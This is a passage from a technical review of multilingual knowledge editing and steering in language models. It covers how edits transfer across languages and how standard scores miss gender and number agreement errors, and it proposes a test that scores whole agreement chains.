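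Edits to grammatical number may transfer better than edits to facts, since the number directions of Boguraev and colleagues also changed verbs in other languages. The researchers trained each direction on many sentences, which would tend to average out the quirks of any one wording, whereas ROME computes a residual for a single fact.

### Aligning the languages first

An English edit would have more effect in German and Hindi if the keys in those languages were more like the English ones. Verma and colleagues therefore trained the models before editing, so that the same fact produced similar keys in different languages and different facts produced different keys. They also trained on next-word prediction with Wikipedia text to preserve the models' general abilities. The table gives the results for ROME in Llama.

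| | German | Hindi | Urdu | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share received (α), before | 0.21 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.09 |
| Share received (α), after | 0.86 | 0.62 | 0.52 | 0.58 |
| Share needed (γ), after | 0.49 | 0.26 | 0.22 | 0.30 |
| Orthogonal part, after | 0.86 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| Efficacy, before | 72.6% | 49.6% | 46.7% | 33.6% |
| Efficacy, after | 61.2% | 50.2% | 59.2% | 39.5% |

The training greatly increased the share of the edit that reached each language but left the orthogonal part about as large as before. Too little of the edit had arrived before the training, but afterward too much did, with α larger than γ in all four languages. In German, the difference between them grew from 0.26 to 0.37, which may have contributed to the fall in efficacy. Urdu and Chinese improved, and Hindi hardly changed. In Gemma, ROME's efficacy fell in 14 of 15 combinations of language and layer.

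The training also lowered Llama's accuracy on XNLI, a test of judging whether one sentence follows from another. Accuracy fell by 4 to 8 percentage points in every language, from 50 to 45 percent in English and from 45 to 37 percent in Urdu. Training for more than two rounds made Llama noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text, particularly in Chinese. Gemma's perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) in Urdu rose from about 15 to nearly 300 by the fifth round. A model that predicts Urdu that badly is unlikely to make adjectives and verbs agree correctly, even if it has learned the new facts.

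### Editing Chinese and English separately

Many multilingual editing tests start with English facts and translate them. Hu, Zhou and Xiao (2026) started with Chinese instead when they built *CLM-Bench*. They used a language model to draft facts in 24 fields, such as Chinese literature and history, checked them by hand and paired each with an English version. One edit changes medieval Europe's main form of economy from the manorial system to industrial manufacturing.

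The finished dataset has 1,010 facts. In their main experiments, the researchers edited four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, making 1,000 edits at once in Chinese or in English, or 2,000 across both languages. The table shows how well Llama 3 8B reproduced the new answers after edits with MEMIT and with PMET, a related method.

| Method | Language of the edits | Score in Chinese | Score in English |
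|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT | Chinese | 63.2% | 19.6% |
| MEMIT | English | 44.4% | 75.5% |
| MEMIT | Both | 63.2% | 72.7% |
| PMET | Chinese | 41.8% | 19.5% |
| PMET | English | 43.2% | 19.6% |
| PMET | Both | 43.2% | 19.9% |

Edits made with MEMIT may have hardly transferred between English and Chinese. The model scored 44.4 percent in Chinese after English edits and 19.6 percent in English after Chinese edits, but an unedited model might have scored about the same. The published tables don't include scores for the unedited model. With PMET, however, the scores were almost the same whichever language the researchers edited, so that method probably had little effect on these facts. If so, an unedited model would score around 43 percent in Chinese and 20 percent in English, perhaps because the scoring gives credit for individual matching tokens.

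Hu and colleagues also compared the changes that MEMIT made to the weights of one layer. The Chinese and English changes were nearly at right angles, with a cosine similarity of 0.03 to 0.04. By itself, this is weak evidence that the model keeps the languages separate, because two unrelated changes to almost 59 million weights would also be nearly at right angles. The same measurement for two sets of English edits would make the figure easier to interpret.

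When the researchers edited both languages together, the change was close to the sum of the two separate changes (cosine similarity above 0.97). This is likely for any edits whose keys have little in common, because MEMIT's formula adds up a contribution from each fact. The result is still useful in practice, since editing both languages gave Llama nearly the same score in each as editing that language alone.

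Edits made in one language can damage a model's output in another even when the new facts don't transfer. After 1,000 Chinese edits with AlphaEdit, Llama 3 scored 1.9 percent on the new facts in Chinese and 4.1 percent in English, well below what an unedited model would probably score. Its answers to unrelated questions also changed almost completely in both languages. Checking the English output would have revealed this damage but not its cause.

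### Keeping edits in different languages from interfering

If an edit doesn't carry over to other languages, a developer can repeat it in each one, but later edits may then undo earlier ones. *Mitigating Negative Interference in Multilingual Sequential Knowledge Editing through Null-Space Constraints* (Sun, Qu and colleagues, 2025) addresses this problem with LangEdit, a method that predates CLM-Bench. LangEdit edits the model in batches of 100 facts and restricts each batch to directions that the keys of earlier batches don't use.

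In a toy example, an English edit used the key (1, 0) and a Spanish edit now has the key (1, 2). LangEdit makes the new change depend only on the second number. The change still affects the output for the Spanish key, but the English key's second number is 0, so its output stays unchanged. AlphaEdit works similarly but protects a fixed set of older knowledge, while LangEdit updates the protected set after every batch.

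The researchers made 2,400 edits to Llama 3 8B, 400 in each of English, German, Dutch, Spanish, French and Chinese. They counted an edit as successful only if the new answer was the model's most probable one, a stricter test than the one Verma and colleagues used. They also measured performance on four multilingual tasks, such as answering questions about a passage and recognising names.

| | New answers correct | Multilingual tasks (F1 score) |
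|---|---|---|
| Before editing | 31.2% | 69.3 |
| MEMIT | 1.5% | 4.5 |
| AlphaEdit | 80.3% | 60.6 |
| LangEdit | 82.5% | 66.2 |

LangEdit's advantage over AlphaEdit is small for the new facts and larger for the multilingual tasks. None of the four tasks requires the model to write sentences whose words must agree grammatically. AlphaEdit did well here but collapsed in the experiment by Hu and colleagues, so the outcome depends heavily on the facts, the batch size and other details.

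In a smaller test, Sun and colleagues asked about edited facts in languages where they had not made the edits. Scores rose from about 32 percent before editing to 56 percent among French and Spanish, and from about 31 percent to between 56 and 59 percent among English, German and Dutch. These gains are roughly half the gain from editing in all the languages. Edited facts can therefore spread between related languages that share an alphabet. The test included only LangEdit, so it doesn't show whether the method itself helps them spread.

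Another approach is to edit only in English and use translation software for the other languages. When the researchers tried this with AlphaEdit and Google Translate, 63.0 percent of the new answers were correct, and the score on the multilingual tasks was 75.5, higher than before editing. With this approach, correct grammatical agreement would depend on the translation software.

### Stopping French without removing it

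An edit can also target a whole language. *Sparse Autoencoder Feature Unlearning is Shallow* reports that suppressing one French feature stopped Gemma 3 from writing French but not from understanding it. The model also did as well as before on MMLU, a broad exam of knowledge and reasoning. The paper concludes that editing such features biases a model's output without changing its knowledge, and suggests that the same may be true of other kinds of edit.

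The autoencoder may be part of the explanation. *Language Defaults Before Content* (2026) points out that changing features can't affect the part of an activation that the autoencoder doesn't capture. Gemma's understanding of French could depend on that part or on other features.

A feature for French may also be too broad to control agreement. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) lists the tokens that French-specific features promote in Llama 3.2 1B. One feature promotes *le*, *la* and *les*, the masculine, feminine and plural forms of "the". Turning it down would make all three less likely, but something else in the model must determine which one appears.

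The French result matters for unlearning, which means editing a model to remove specific knowledge, such as how to make a weapon. If the edit only stops the model from expressing that knowledge in English, the model may still reveal it when asked in another language. Verma and colleagues warn that safety edits could fail in this way, though they didn't test any. Testing unlearning would require asking in several languages and checking whether the model can still use the knowledge without stating it.

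### Does rich morphology make editing harder?

Some earlier researchers attributed poor results in other languages to grammar. In *Breaking Boundaries*, Banerjee, Halder and colleagues (2024) write that ROME and MEMIT have trouble with "highly agglutinative or morphologically rich languages". Morphology is the way words change form, and agglutinative languages such as Tamil build long words from many endings. If the claim were true, languages with long agreement chains might be harder to edit for that reason alone.

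The researchers edited about 550 facts per dataset in English, then asked for them in seven other languages. For CounterFact and ROME, the share of answers containing the expected text was as follows.

| Language | Model | Correct after English edits |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish | Mistral 7B | 57% |
| German | Mistral 7B | 50% |
| French | Mistral 7B | 49% |
| Italian | Mistral 7B | 47% |
| Hindi | OpenHathi 7B | 56% |
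| Kannada | Kan-LLaMA 7B | 1% |
| Tamil | Tamil-LLaMA 7B | 0% |

The low scores in Tamil and Kannada fit the claim, but each language has its own model, its own script and much less training text than the European languages. Any of these differences could explain the scores. Hindi, which marks gender on verbs and many adjectives, did about as well as Spanish. That result is also fragile, since MEMIT scored only 2 percent in the same Hindi test.

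Later results also count against the claim. Verma and colleagues found that English edits held better in German than in Chinese with all three methods. If inflection were the main obstacle, the edits should hold better in Chinese, whose nouns and verbs hardly change form, than in German, which has three genders and four cases.

They also compared Hindi and Urdu, which have nearly the same grammar but different scripts. With ROME in Llama, Hindi edits hardly affected the Urdu answers and vice versa, so similar grammar was not enough for an edit to carry over. With AlphaEdit, however, Hindi edits to CounterFact facts changed the Urdu answers almost as much as the Hindi ones, so a different script doesn't always prevent transfer.

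An older experiment avoided inflected answers. In *Cross-lingual Editing in Multilingual Language Models*, Beniwal, D and Singh (2024) had models label statements such as "The President of the USA is Donald Trump" as either "supports" or "refutes". Each edit reversed the label for one statement, and the researchers then checked the label for a reworded version in another language. They made the edits with MEND, in which a second network computes the changes to the weights. The table shows results for multilingual BERT with edits to its middle layers.

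| Language of the edit | English | French | Spanish | Hindi | Gujarati | Bengali |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 97% | 94% | 95% | 75% | 63% | 72% |
| Hindi | 60% | 63% | 65% | 97% | 87% | 88% |

The edits weakened when carried between European and Indian languages but held fairly well among the three Indian languages, each of which has its own script. In BLOOM-560M, a small text-generating model, English edits also carried over better to French and Spanish than to the Indian languages. The pattern could reflect vocabulary, script or training text as well as grammar, but not trouble with word endings in the answers, because the model didn't have to inflect them.

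### What a short answer leaves out

In the experiments with ROME and its successors, the new answer is usually a word or short phrase. Verma and colleagues examined 382 zsRE facts whose answers had 1 to 16 tokens, with a median of 3. In a full sentence, a new answer may require other words to change or need a different ending itself.

| Edit | Old sentence | New sentence | Required form |
|---|---|---|---|
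| The pianist plays the guitar | *Toca el piano* (Spanish) | *Toca la guitarra* | Feminine article |
| The Eiffel Tower is in Rome | *Èjfeleva bašnja naxoditsja v Pariže* (Russian) | *Èjfeleva bašnja naxoditsja v Rime* | Case ending on *Rim* ("Rome") |
| The Netherlands won the 2010 World Cup | *España ganó el Mundial* (Spanish) | *Los Países Bajos ganaron el Mundial* | Plural article and verb |

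A test that compares the probabilities of *piano* and *guitarra* doesn't show whether the model would write *la* before the guitar. It can also make a good edit look like a failure. Suppose the edit makes the guitar 10 times as likely as the piano, but the test sentence ends in *toca el*, which makes *piano* 100 times as likely as *guitarra* (both figures are invented). *Piano* is still 10 times as likely overall, even though the model might have written *toca la guitarra* if it could choose the article itself.

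Sometimes the word that should change is in the test prompt. If an edit replaces a male prime minister with a woman, *el primer ministro* should become *la primera ministra* in Spanish. A test that asks the model to complete *El primer ministro es* with a name already supplies the masculine form.

Matching the text of an answer has similar problems. "She plays the guitar" is *Ona igraet na gitare* in Russian, but a dataset might list the answer in its dictionary form, *gitara*. A search for that exact word would reject the correct sentence and accept the ungrammatical *Ona igraet na gitara*. Banerjee and colleagues also report a looser score that accepts an answer if its spelling is more than 80 percent similar to the expected one. By that rule, *cansado* would count as a match for *cansada*, since only one letter in seven differs. They list confusion among German *der*, *die* and *das* as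 one kind of error in multilingual editing but don't say how often it occurred.

There is some reason to expect correct agreement after a fact edit. ROME acts at the pianist's name, before the model has written an article, so the model's ordinary grammar could still choose *la* to go with *guitarra*. But the search for v₁ optimises for one particular English word, so the residual might favour the word "guitar" more than the idea of a guitar, and the effect on a Spanish article is hard to predict.

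Verma and colleagues leave the grammatical side effects of editing to future work. They cite Niu and colleagues, whose edits to individual units also affected patterns of word use, and say they can't rule out that an English edit changes how a model handles the grammar of another language. If it did, the edit could lower the score for a fact in Hindi by disrupting the model's Hindi grammar, even if the new fact had transferred.

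## What do English evaluations miss, and what would a better test measure?

An edit that turned the doctor into a woman but left the last adjective masculine, as in *La nueva médica está cansado*, would count as a success on most of the usual scores. Researchers designed these scores for English or for questions with short answers, and hardly any compare the words of a sentence with one another.

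### Which scores would detect a wrong ending

The standard scores for fact edits come from *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022), which introduced ROME and the CounterFact dataset. Efficacy and specificity both compare the probabilities of the new and old answers, so neither requires the model to write a sentence. Efficacy, as in the cross-language tests, makes this comparison for the edited subject, while specificity makes it for related subjects. For example, after an edit to one pianist's instrument, the model should still favor "piano" for other pianists.

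Another standard score, fluency, does use text that the model has written, but it measures repetition. As *AlphaEdit* (2024) explains, it depends on how varied the two-word and three-word sequences are. For each length, a program computes the entropy

H = −Σ f log₂ f

where f is the share of the text's sequences that are the same as a given one. H is low if the model keeps repeating itself. The final score gives three-word sequences twice the weight of two-word ones. In the doctor sentence, every sequence occurs once whether the last word is *cansada* or *cansado*, so the mistake doesn't affect the score.

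A grammatical mistake can even raise the fluency score, H. *La médica está cansada. La enfermera está cansada* ("The doctor is tired. The nurse is tired") repeats *está cansada*, and its H for two-word sequences is 2.52. Changing the second *cansada* to the masculine *cansado* breaks agreement but removes the repetition, so H rises to 2.81. *See the Unseen* (2024) warns that this score is "definitely not the Fluency in our common sense", but researchers still use it, for example in *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (2026).

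Steering studies often have another language model grade the output. *AxBench* (2025), a widely used benchmark, has the judge give three grades from 0 to 2: for including the intended concept, for following the instruction and for fluency. The benchmark needs the fluency grade because a steered model can otherwise score well by writing disconnected fragments about the concept. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) gives the formula for the overall score:

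score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

If a judge noticed *cansado* and lowered only the fluency grade, from 2 to 1, the overall score would fall from 2 to 1.5. The concept grade should stay the same, because under the prompt printed in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026), the judge must assess the concept "without regard for grammar or logical coherence".

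The fluency grade also assumes that the output is in English. In *Steerable by Design* (2026), it rates whether a reply is "coherent English". A judge that followed this literally would give a perfect Spanish sentence a low grade. The evidence that such judges are reliable comes from a small test. According to *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026), five people each graded 30 texts for AxBench, and the judge's grades had a correlation of 0.58 with theirs. The people's grades correlated about as closely with one another (0.57), but neither figure measures how often the judge or the people would notice a wrong ending.

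Translating the prompt into Spanish might not be enough. In *M-GATE*, Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený (2026) asked more than 50 models whether sentences in 30 languages were grammatical. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is guessing, the best model scored 0.36, and models accepted bad sentences more often than they rejected good ones. Linguists wrote the sentences around difficult points of grammar and kept the ones that models found hardest, so an agreement error like *La nueva médica está cansado* should be much easier to catch. Still, a judge that tends to accept errors would make edits look better than they are. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) reports that models are generally worse than people at interpreting fluency.

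| Score | What it depends on | Effect of *cansado* instead of *cansada* |
|---|---|---|
| Efficacy and specificity of fact edits | Probabilities of two answers | None |
| Fluency of fact edits | Variety of word sequences | None, or a small change in either direction |
| Classifiers for grammatical edits | One label for the whole sentence | Often none |
| Judge's concept grade | Presence of the concept | None, if the judge follows the prompt |
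| Judge's fluency grade | Judge's impression of the text | Lower, if the judge notices |

### Four words at 90 percent

Counting correct words would detect the mistake, but an average over words can still be misleading. The doctor sentence has four words to change, the noun *médico* and its three targets. Suppose an edit changes each of them correctly in 90 percent of sentences. If the words succeed or fail independently, the share of sentences with all four correct is

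0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.656

or about 66 percent. If the words always succeed or fail together, the share is 90 percent, and the remaining sentences are masculine throughout. The worst case is that no sentence has more than one wrong word. Each of the four words then fails in a different 10 percent of sentences, which leaves only 60 percent correct.

If each of n words in a sentence is correct with probability p, the share of sentences that are entirely correct is at most p and at least 1 − n(1 − p), or zero if that is negative.

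| Words to change | All correct, if independent | Possible range |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 90% |
| 2 | 81% | 80–90% |
| 4 | 66% | 60–90% |
| 6 | 53% | 40–90% |

For the doctor sentence, the same 90 percent score for individual words is therefore compatible with anywhere from 0 to 40 percent of sentences mixing genders. If errors were independent across words, each word would need to be correct 97.4 percent of the time for 90 percent of sentences to be entirely correct.

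An English gender edit often has to change only a pronoun, in which case the word and sentence scores are the same. In Spanish, where several words may have to change, the two scores can differ widely. An edit that scores 90 percent in English and 66 percent on whole sentences in Spanish might work equally well on each word in both languages. A comparison of word scores alone could miss that many more of the Spanish sentences are ungrammatical.

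### Tests that compare two given sentences

Like BLiMP, most existing tests of agreement in other languages compare the probabilities of the two sentences in a minimal pair, such as "The boys walk" and "The boys walks". *MultiBLiMP 1.0* (Jumelet, Weissweiler and colleagues, 2025) contains 128,321 such pairs in 101 languages, created automatically from text with grammatical annotations. The pairs test whether verbs and participles agree with their subject in number, person or gender, but they don't test articles or adjectives.

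Llama 3 8B, about the size of the models in many editing experiments, chose correctly in 86.9 percent of pairs on average across languages. It scored 96.2 percent in the languages with the most text online and 77.2 percent in those with the least. *Copy First, Translate Later* (2026) calls the test fairly simple because models with only 125 million parameters average 95.8 percent in European languages. That could help in testing edits, since a large drop from such a high score would clearly indicate damage.

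The test would have to break the average down by gender, though. Suppose a model scores 95 percent on both masculine and feminine subjects, and an edit toward feminine forms lowers the masculine score to 88 percent and raises the feminine score to 100 percent. The average falls by only one point, even though the model now makes more than twice as many mistakes with masculine subjects.

*RuBLiMP* (Taktasheva, Bazhukov and colleagues, 2024) contains 45 sets of 1,000 Russian sentence pairs, some of which test whether adjectives and determiners match their noun in gender, number or case. Native speakers scored above 95 percent on every set, and the best of the 25 models tested did worse overall. Adding a distracting word between the subject and the verb lowered some models' accuracy by up to 10 percentage points. Similar distracting words might make an edit more likely to miss an adjective far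 from its noun.

In all of these tests, the model compares complete sentences that differ in one place, but an edit acts while the model is writing. If the edited model has just written *El* instead of *La*, it must then choose between *nuevo* and *nueva* after the wrong article. The tests miss this situation because their sentence pairs are otherwise correct.

### Checking sentences that a model has written

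*Evaluating the Morphosyntactic Well-formedness of Generated Texts* (Pratapa, Anastasopoulos and colleagues, 2021) introduces L'AMBRE, a program that looks for agreement errors in any text. It builds a dependency tree and labels each word's gender, number and other properties. Then it checks the linked words against rules such as "a German adjective has the same gender, number and case as its noun". The program learns these rules from annotated text by looking for properties that match more than 90 percent of the time. A text's score is based on how often it follows the rules.

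Researchers could run the program directly on an edited model's output, but it misses most errors. Pratapa and colleagues tested it on texts by people learning German or Russian, in which teachers or linguists had marked the mistakes.

| Agreement rules | German | Russian |
|---|---|---|
| Share of marked errors that the program found | 33% | 21% |
| Share of its warnings that were marked errors | 43% | 22% |

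A language model's output would probably be easier to check than learners' writing, which contains misspellings and many other mistakes. But a more basic problem would remain, because programs that label words learn from correct text, where agreement is almost always right. When Pratapa and colleagues changed the ending of a word, standard programs became over 30 percent less accurate at labeling it. A program that labeled *cansado* as feminine because it follows the feminine *médica* would hide the error it was supposed to find. Training on sentences with deliberate mistakes reduced this problem.

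Some false alarms came from ambiguous word forms. German *werden* ("will") can go with "we" or "they", but the program nearly always labeled it as the form for "they". Correcting for such cases raised the share of justified warnings in German by almost 7 percentage points. Spanish *triste* ("sad") would need similar treatment because it is correct for both men and women.

### Translation tests built around one noun

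*Evaluating Gender Bias in Machine Translation* (Stanovsky, Smith and Zettlemoyer, 2019) introduced WinoMT, the best-known test of gender in translation. One of its sentences is "The doctor asked the nurse to help her in the operation", in which "her" refers to the doctor. A program finds the word for "doctor" in the translation and checks whether it is feminine. All six systems in the study made mistakes that followed gender stereotypes in all eight target languages.

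Renduchintala and Williams use a similar method for 20 languages in *Investigating Failures of Automatic Translation in the Case of Unambiguous Gender* (2021). Their best results for a model with 1.2 billion parameters were 73 percent correct in German and 72 percent in Portuguese. They check only whether the noun for the occupation has the right gender, not whether it is the right noun. In their example of a correct answer, the Spanish translation of "My sister is a carpenter" uses *carpenteria*, but the word for a female carpenter is *carpintera*.

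A translation such as *La nueva médica está cansado* would pass tests of this kind. *Are All Spanish Doctors Male?* (Kappl, 2025) also uses the article before the noun, but only to help assign the person a single gender. GPT-4o-mini scored 95.8 percent from German into Spanish and 55.4 percent into Russian. Some of that difference may come from the test itself, because the program often couldn't match the German noun to its translation or identify the gender. Kappl also reports scores without those cases.

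Dawkins, Nejadgholi and Lo (2024), in *WMT24 Test Suite*, tested adjectives instead. They had systems translate short English dialogues into Spanish, Czech and Icelandic, then used dictionaries to find the adjectives' gender. Characters in the dialogues describe themselves or each other, as in "I think I'm courageous". GPT-4 chose the right Spanish form 99.0 percent of the time when a character's gender matched the stereotype associated with the description, but only 52.7 percent when it didn't.

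When two adjectives described the same person at different points in a dialogue, a system that got the first one wrong was likely to get the second wrong too. Dawkins and colleagues suggest that the systems may have been keeping the adjectives consistent. A model's tendency to make words agree can therefore spread a mistake instead of correcting it. If an edit misses one word early in a text, that word might keep later words masculine too.

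### Scoring whole agreement chains

The best evidence about how often chains break comes from speech translation. In *Breeding Gender-aware Direct Speech Translation Systems*, Gaido, Savoldi and colleagues (2020) tried several ways of giving a system the speaker's gender, so that sentences such as "I was the classic Asian student" would match it in Italian and French. One resembles steering because it adds a vector for the speaker's gender to the embedding of every word the system has written so far. Unlike with a steering vector, the system was trained with this vector. The table gives the Italian results. BLEU measures how much a translation's wording overlaps with that of a human translation.

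| How the system got the speaker's gender | BLEU | Gendered words correct |
|---|---|---|
| Only from the voice | 27.5 | 56% |
| Vector added to every written word | 22.1 | 61% |
| Marker at the start of the translation | 26.2 | 67% |
| Separate systems for men and women | 27.8 | 87% |

The added vector did the most damage to the translations and improved gender accuracy the least. A general quality score such as BLEU is not enough, because fewer than 3 percent of the words in the test depended on the speaker's gender, and getting all of them wrong would hardly affect the score.

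Gaido and colleagues then read 100 translated passages from each of three systems (all but the one with the added vector). A noun and its modifiers always had the same gender, as in *la classica studentessa asiatica*, but words without a grammatical link sometimes differed. For example, two systems translated a woman's "As a researcher, a professor" into French with the feminine *chercheuse* but the masculine *professeur*. One would expect this pattern if the systems matched the gender of grammatically linked words but assigned the speaker's gender separately for each noun.

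In a much larger follow-up study, *Under the Morphosyntactic Lens*, Savoldi, Gaido and colleagues (2022) marked more than 1,000 agreement chains in human translations of TED talks into Spanish, French and Italian. A chain counted as correct if every word had the right gender, consistently wrong if every word had the other gender, and mixed if it contained both. They tested two small systems for each language, one that generates text in pieces of words and one that generates it letter by letter.

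| Language | System writes in | Correct | Consistently wrong | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | Pieces of words | 74.3% | 24.6% | 1.2% |
| Spanish | Letters | 78.4% | 21.0% | 0.6% |
| French | Pieces of words | 67.9% | 31.0% | 1.2% |
| French | Letters | 76.7% | 22.3% | 1.0% |
| Italian | Pieces of words | 71.7% | 27.5% | 0.7% |
| Italian | Letters | 78.5% | 20.0% | 1.5% |

The systems often got the gender wrong, but when they did, they almost always got it wrong for the whole chain. In the first row, about 75 percent of the words must have had the right gender. If the words were independent, at least 37 percent of chains would have been mixed, but only 1.2 percent were. These systems were therefore close to the top of the range in the earlier calculation, where the words in a chain are either all right or all wrong.

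The automatic scores cover only the 30 to 50 percent of chains where the system used the same words as the human translator. Savoldi and colleagues checked the remaining 1,200 or so cases by hand and found only three mixed chains. But many of those cases had no chain to judge because the system had made another mistake or reworded the sentence. For example, a system might write *feliz* ("happy"), which is the same for both genders, where the human translator had used *contento*.

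Most of these chains are also short. They consist of a noun with its modifiers or a verb phrase, so *La nueva médica* would count as a chain, but *cansada*, on the other side of the verb, apparently would not be part of it. The few mixed chains were mostly sentences with verbs like "become", such as Italian *è diventata un veterinario* ("she became a vet"), where the participle is feminine and the noun is masculine. Agreement is less strict there, so some of these might not be mistakes.

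More recent studies cover only parts of the question. In the 2026 translation study, articles nearly always matched their nouns, which is consistent with earlier findings, but the study didn't look at adjectives after the verb. None of these studies tested a model with activations or weights edited after training.

### A proposed test

The test proposed here combines parts of these studies. It would classify the output of edited models by Savoldi and colleagues' three outcomes and vary the number of words that have to change.

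A better test would try the same edit on short and long agreement chains. In Spanish, *Está cansada* ("She is tired") has one gendered word, *La nueva médica está cansada* has four, and *La nueva médica española está cansada y enferma* ("The new Spanish doctor is tired and ill") has six. If the gendered words in a sentence are either all correct or all wrong, the share of fully correct sentences should stay about the same as chains get longer. If each word is correct or wrong independently of the others, that share should fall from 90 to 53 percent, as in the earlier table.

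The test languages should differ in how much agreement they require. Turkish would show what a gender edit does to a sentence that shouldn't change, and English would show its effect on pronouns. Spanish and Russian have longer chains of agreeing words, and Swahili could be added for edits to number. Some sentences should also mention a second person of the other gender, or an object such as *el periódico* ("the newspaper"), to check that the edit doesn't change the words that agree with them.

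Native speakers would have to decide in advance which combinations are acceptable, especially for hybrid nouns such as Russian *vrač* ("doctor"). These examples show how the scoring would work if the edit is meant to make the doctor a woman.

| Output | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| *La nueva médica está cansada* | Complete | All four words are feminine |
| *La nueva médica está triste* | Complete | *Triste* has only one form |
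| *El nuevo médico está cansado* | Unchanged | All four words are masculine |
| *La nueva médica está cansado* | Mixed | *Cansado* doesn't match *médica* |
| *Está triste* | Gender not shown | No word could show it |
| *Novyj vrač prišla* | Complete | Russian allows this combination for a woman |
| *Novyj vrač prišel* | Unchanged | Grammatical for a woman, but nothing shows it |
| *Novaja vrač prišel* | Mixed | Russian doesn't allow this combination |

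Two figures would summarize the results. The first is the share of all outputs that are complete. Garbled outputs count toward the total, so ruining difficult sentences can't raise an edit's score. The second is the share of mixed sentences among those that are complete, unchanged or mixed. If 200 outputs include 130 complete, 40 unchanged and 10 mixed sentences, and the other 20 are garbled or don't show gender, the edit succeeds in 65 percent of cases, and 5.6 percent of the 180 sentences that can be judged are mixed.

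These numbers need baselines. Having the unedited model translate sentences that clearly describe a woman would show how often it makes agreement mistakes without the edit. Telling the model "the doctor is a woman" in a prompt would show whether the edit has any advantage over prompting. Adding a random vector of the same length would show how much damage comes from disturbing the activations in any direction. The test should also try the edit at several strengths, starting both before and after the article.

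Word choice needs a separate check, because an edit that made every adjective feminine but also replaced "confident" with "friendly" would get a perfect score for agreement. *On the Integration of Linguistic Features into Statistical and Neural Machine Translation* (2020) describes translation systems that received a tag for the speaker's gender. The tag improved agreement, though not consistently, and also changed the systems' word choices. The thesis warns against making women's speech less assertive in translation.

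The test would need many more sentences than the 64 per setting that Brinkmann and colleagues used. If none of 64 sentences were mixed, the true rate could still be nearly 5 percent. Ruling out a rate above 1 percent takes about 300 sentences with none mixed. Researchers would need around 800 sentences per condition to have a good chance of detecting a rise from 1 to 3 percent.

With that many sentences, a program or a language model would have to do most of the checking. Researchers could measure its reliability by changing one ending in some correct sentences and counting how many of these mistakes it finds. If it finds 80 percent of them without flagging any correct sentences, and then flags 4 percent of an edited model's sentences as mixed, the true figure is probably about 5 percent. Native speakers could then check a sample that includes unflagged sentences.

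### Would the model repair the mismatch itself?

The test might find hardly any mixed sentences. Pratapa and colleagues found that the best systems translating from English into German and Russian in 2018 and 2019 followed grammatical rules about as well as human translators. Even the small systems in Savoldi and colleagues' study kept nearly every chain consistent, though they often chose the wrong gender. If shared representations and ordinary grammar make edited models just as consistent, testing one word per sentence would be almost as informative as testing the whole chain.

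But those systems generated a gender without intervention, and nothing counteracted it while they generated the rest of the sentence. A strong edit can override the model's grammar, as in "all men is created equal". Repair can also undo a late edit by making the later words agree with *El*.

The case for repair would be strong if edited models produced no more mixed sentences than unedited ones, even with six words to change and at strengths where most edits succeed. Mixed sentences might instead be rare when the edit starts before the article but common when it starts afterward. In that case the model can complete a grammatical change but can't reverse one halfway through a sentence, and starting the edit earlier would solve the problem.
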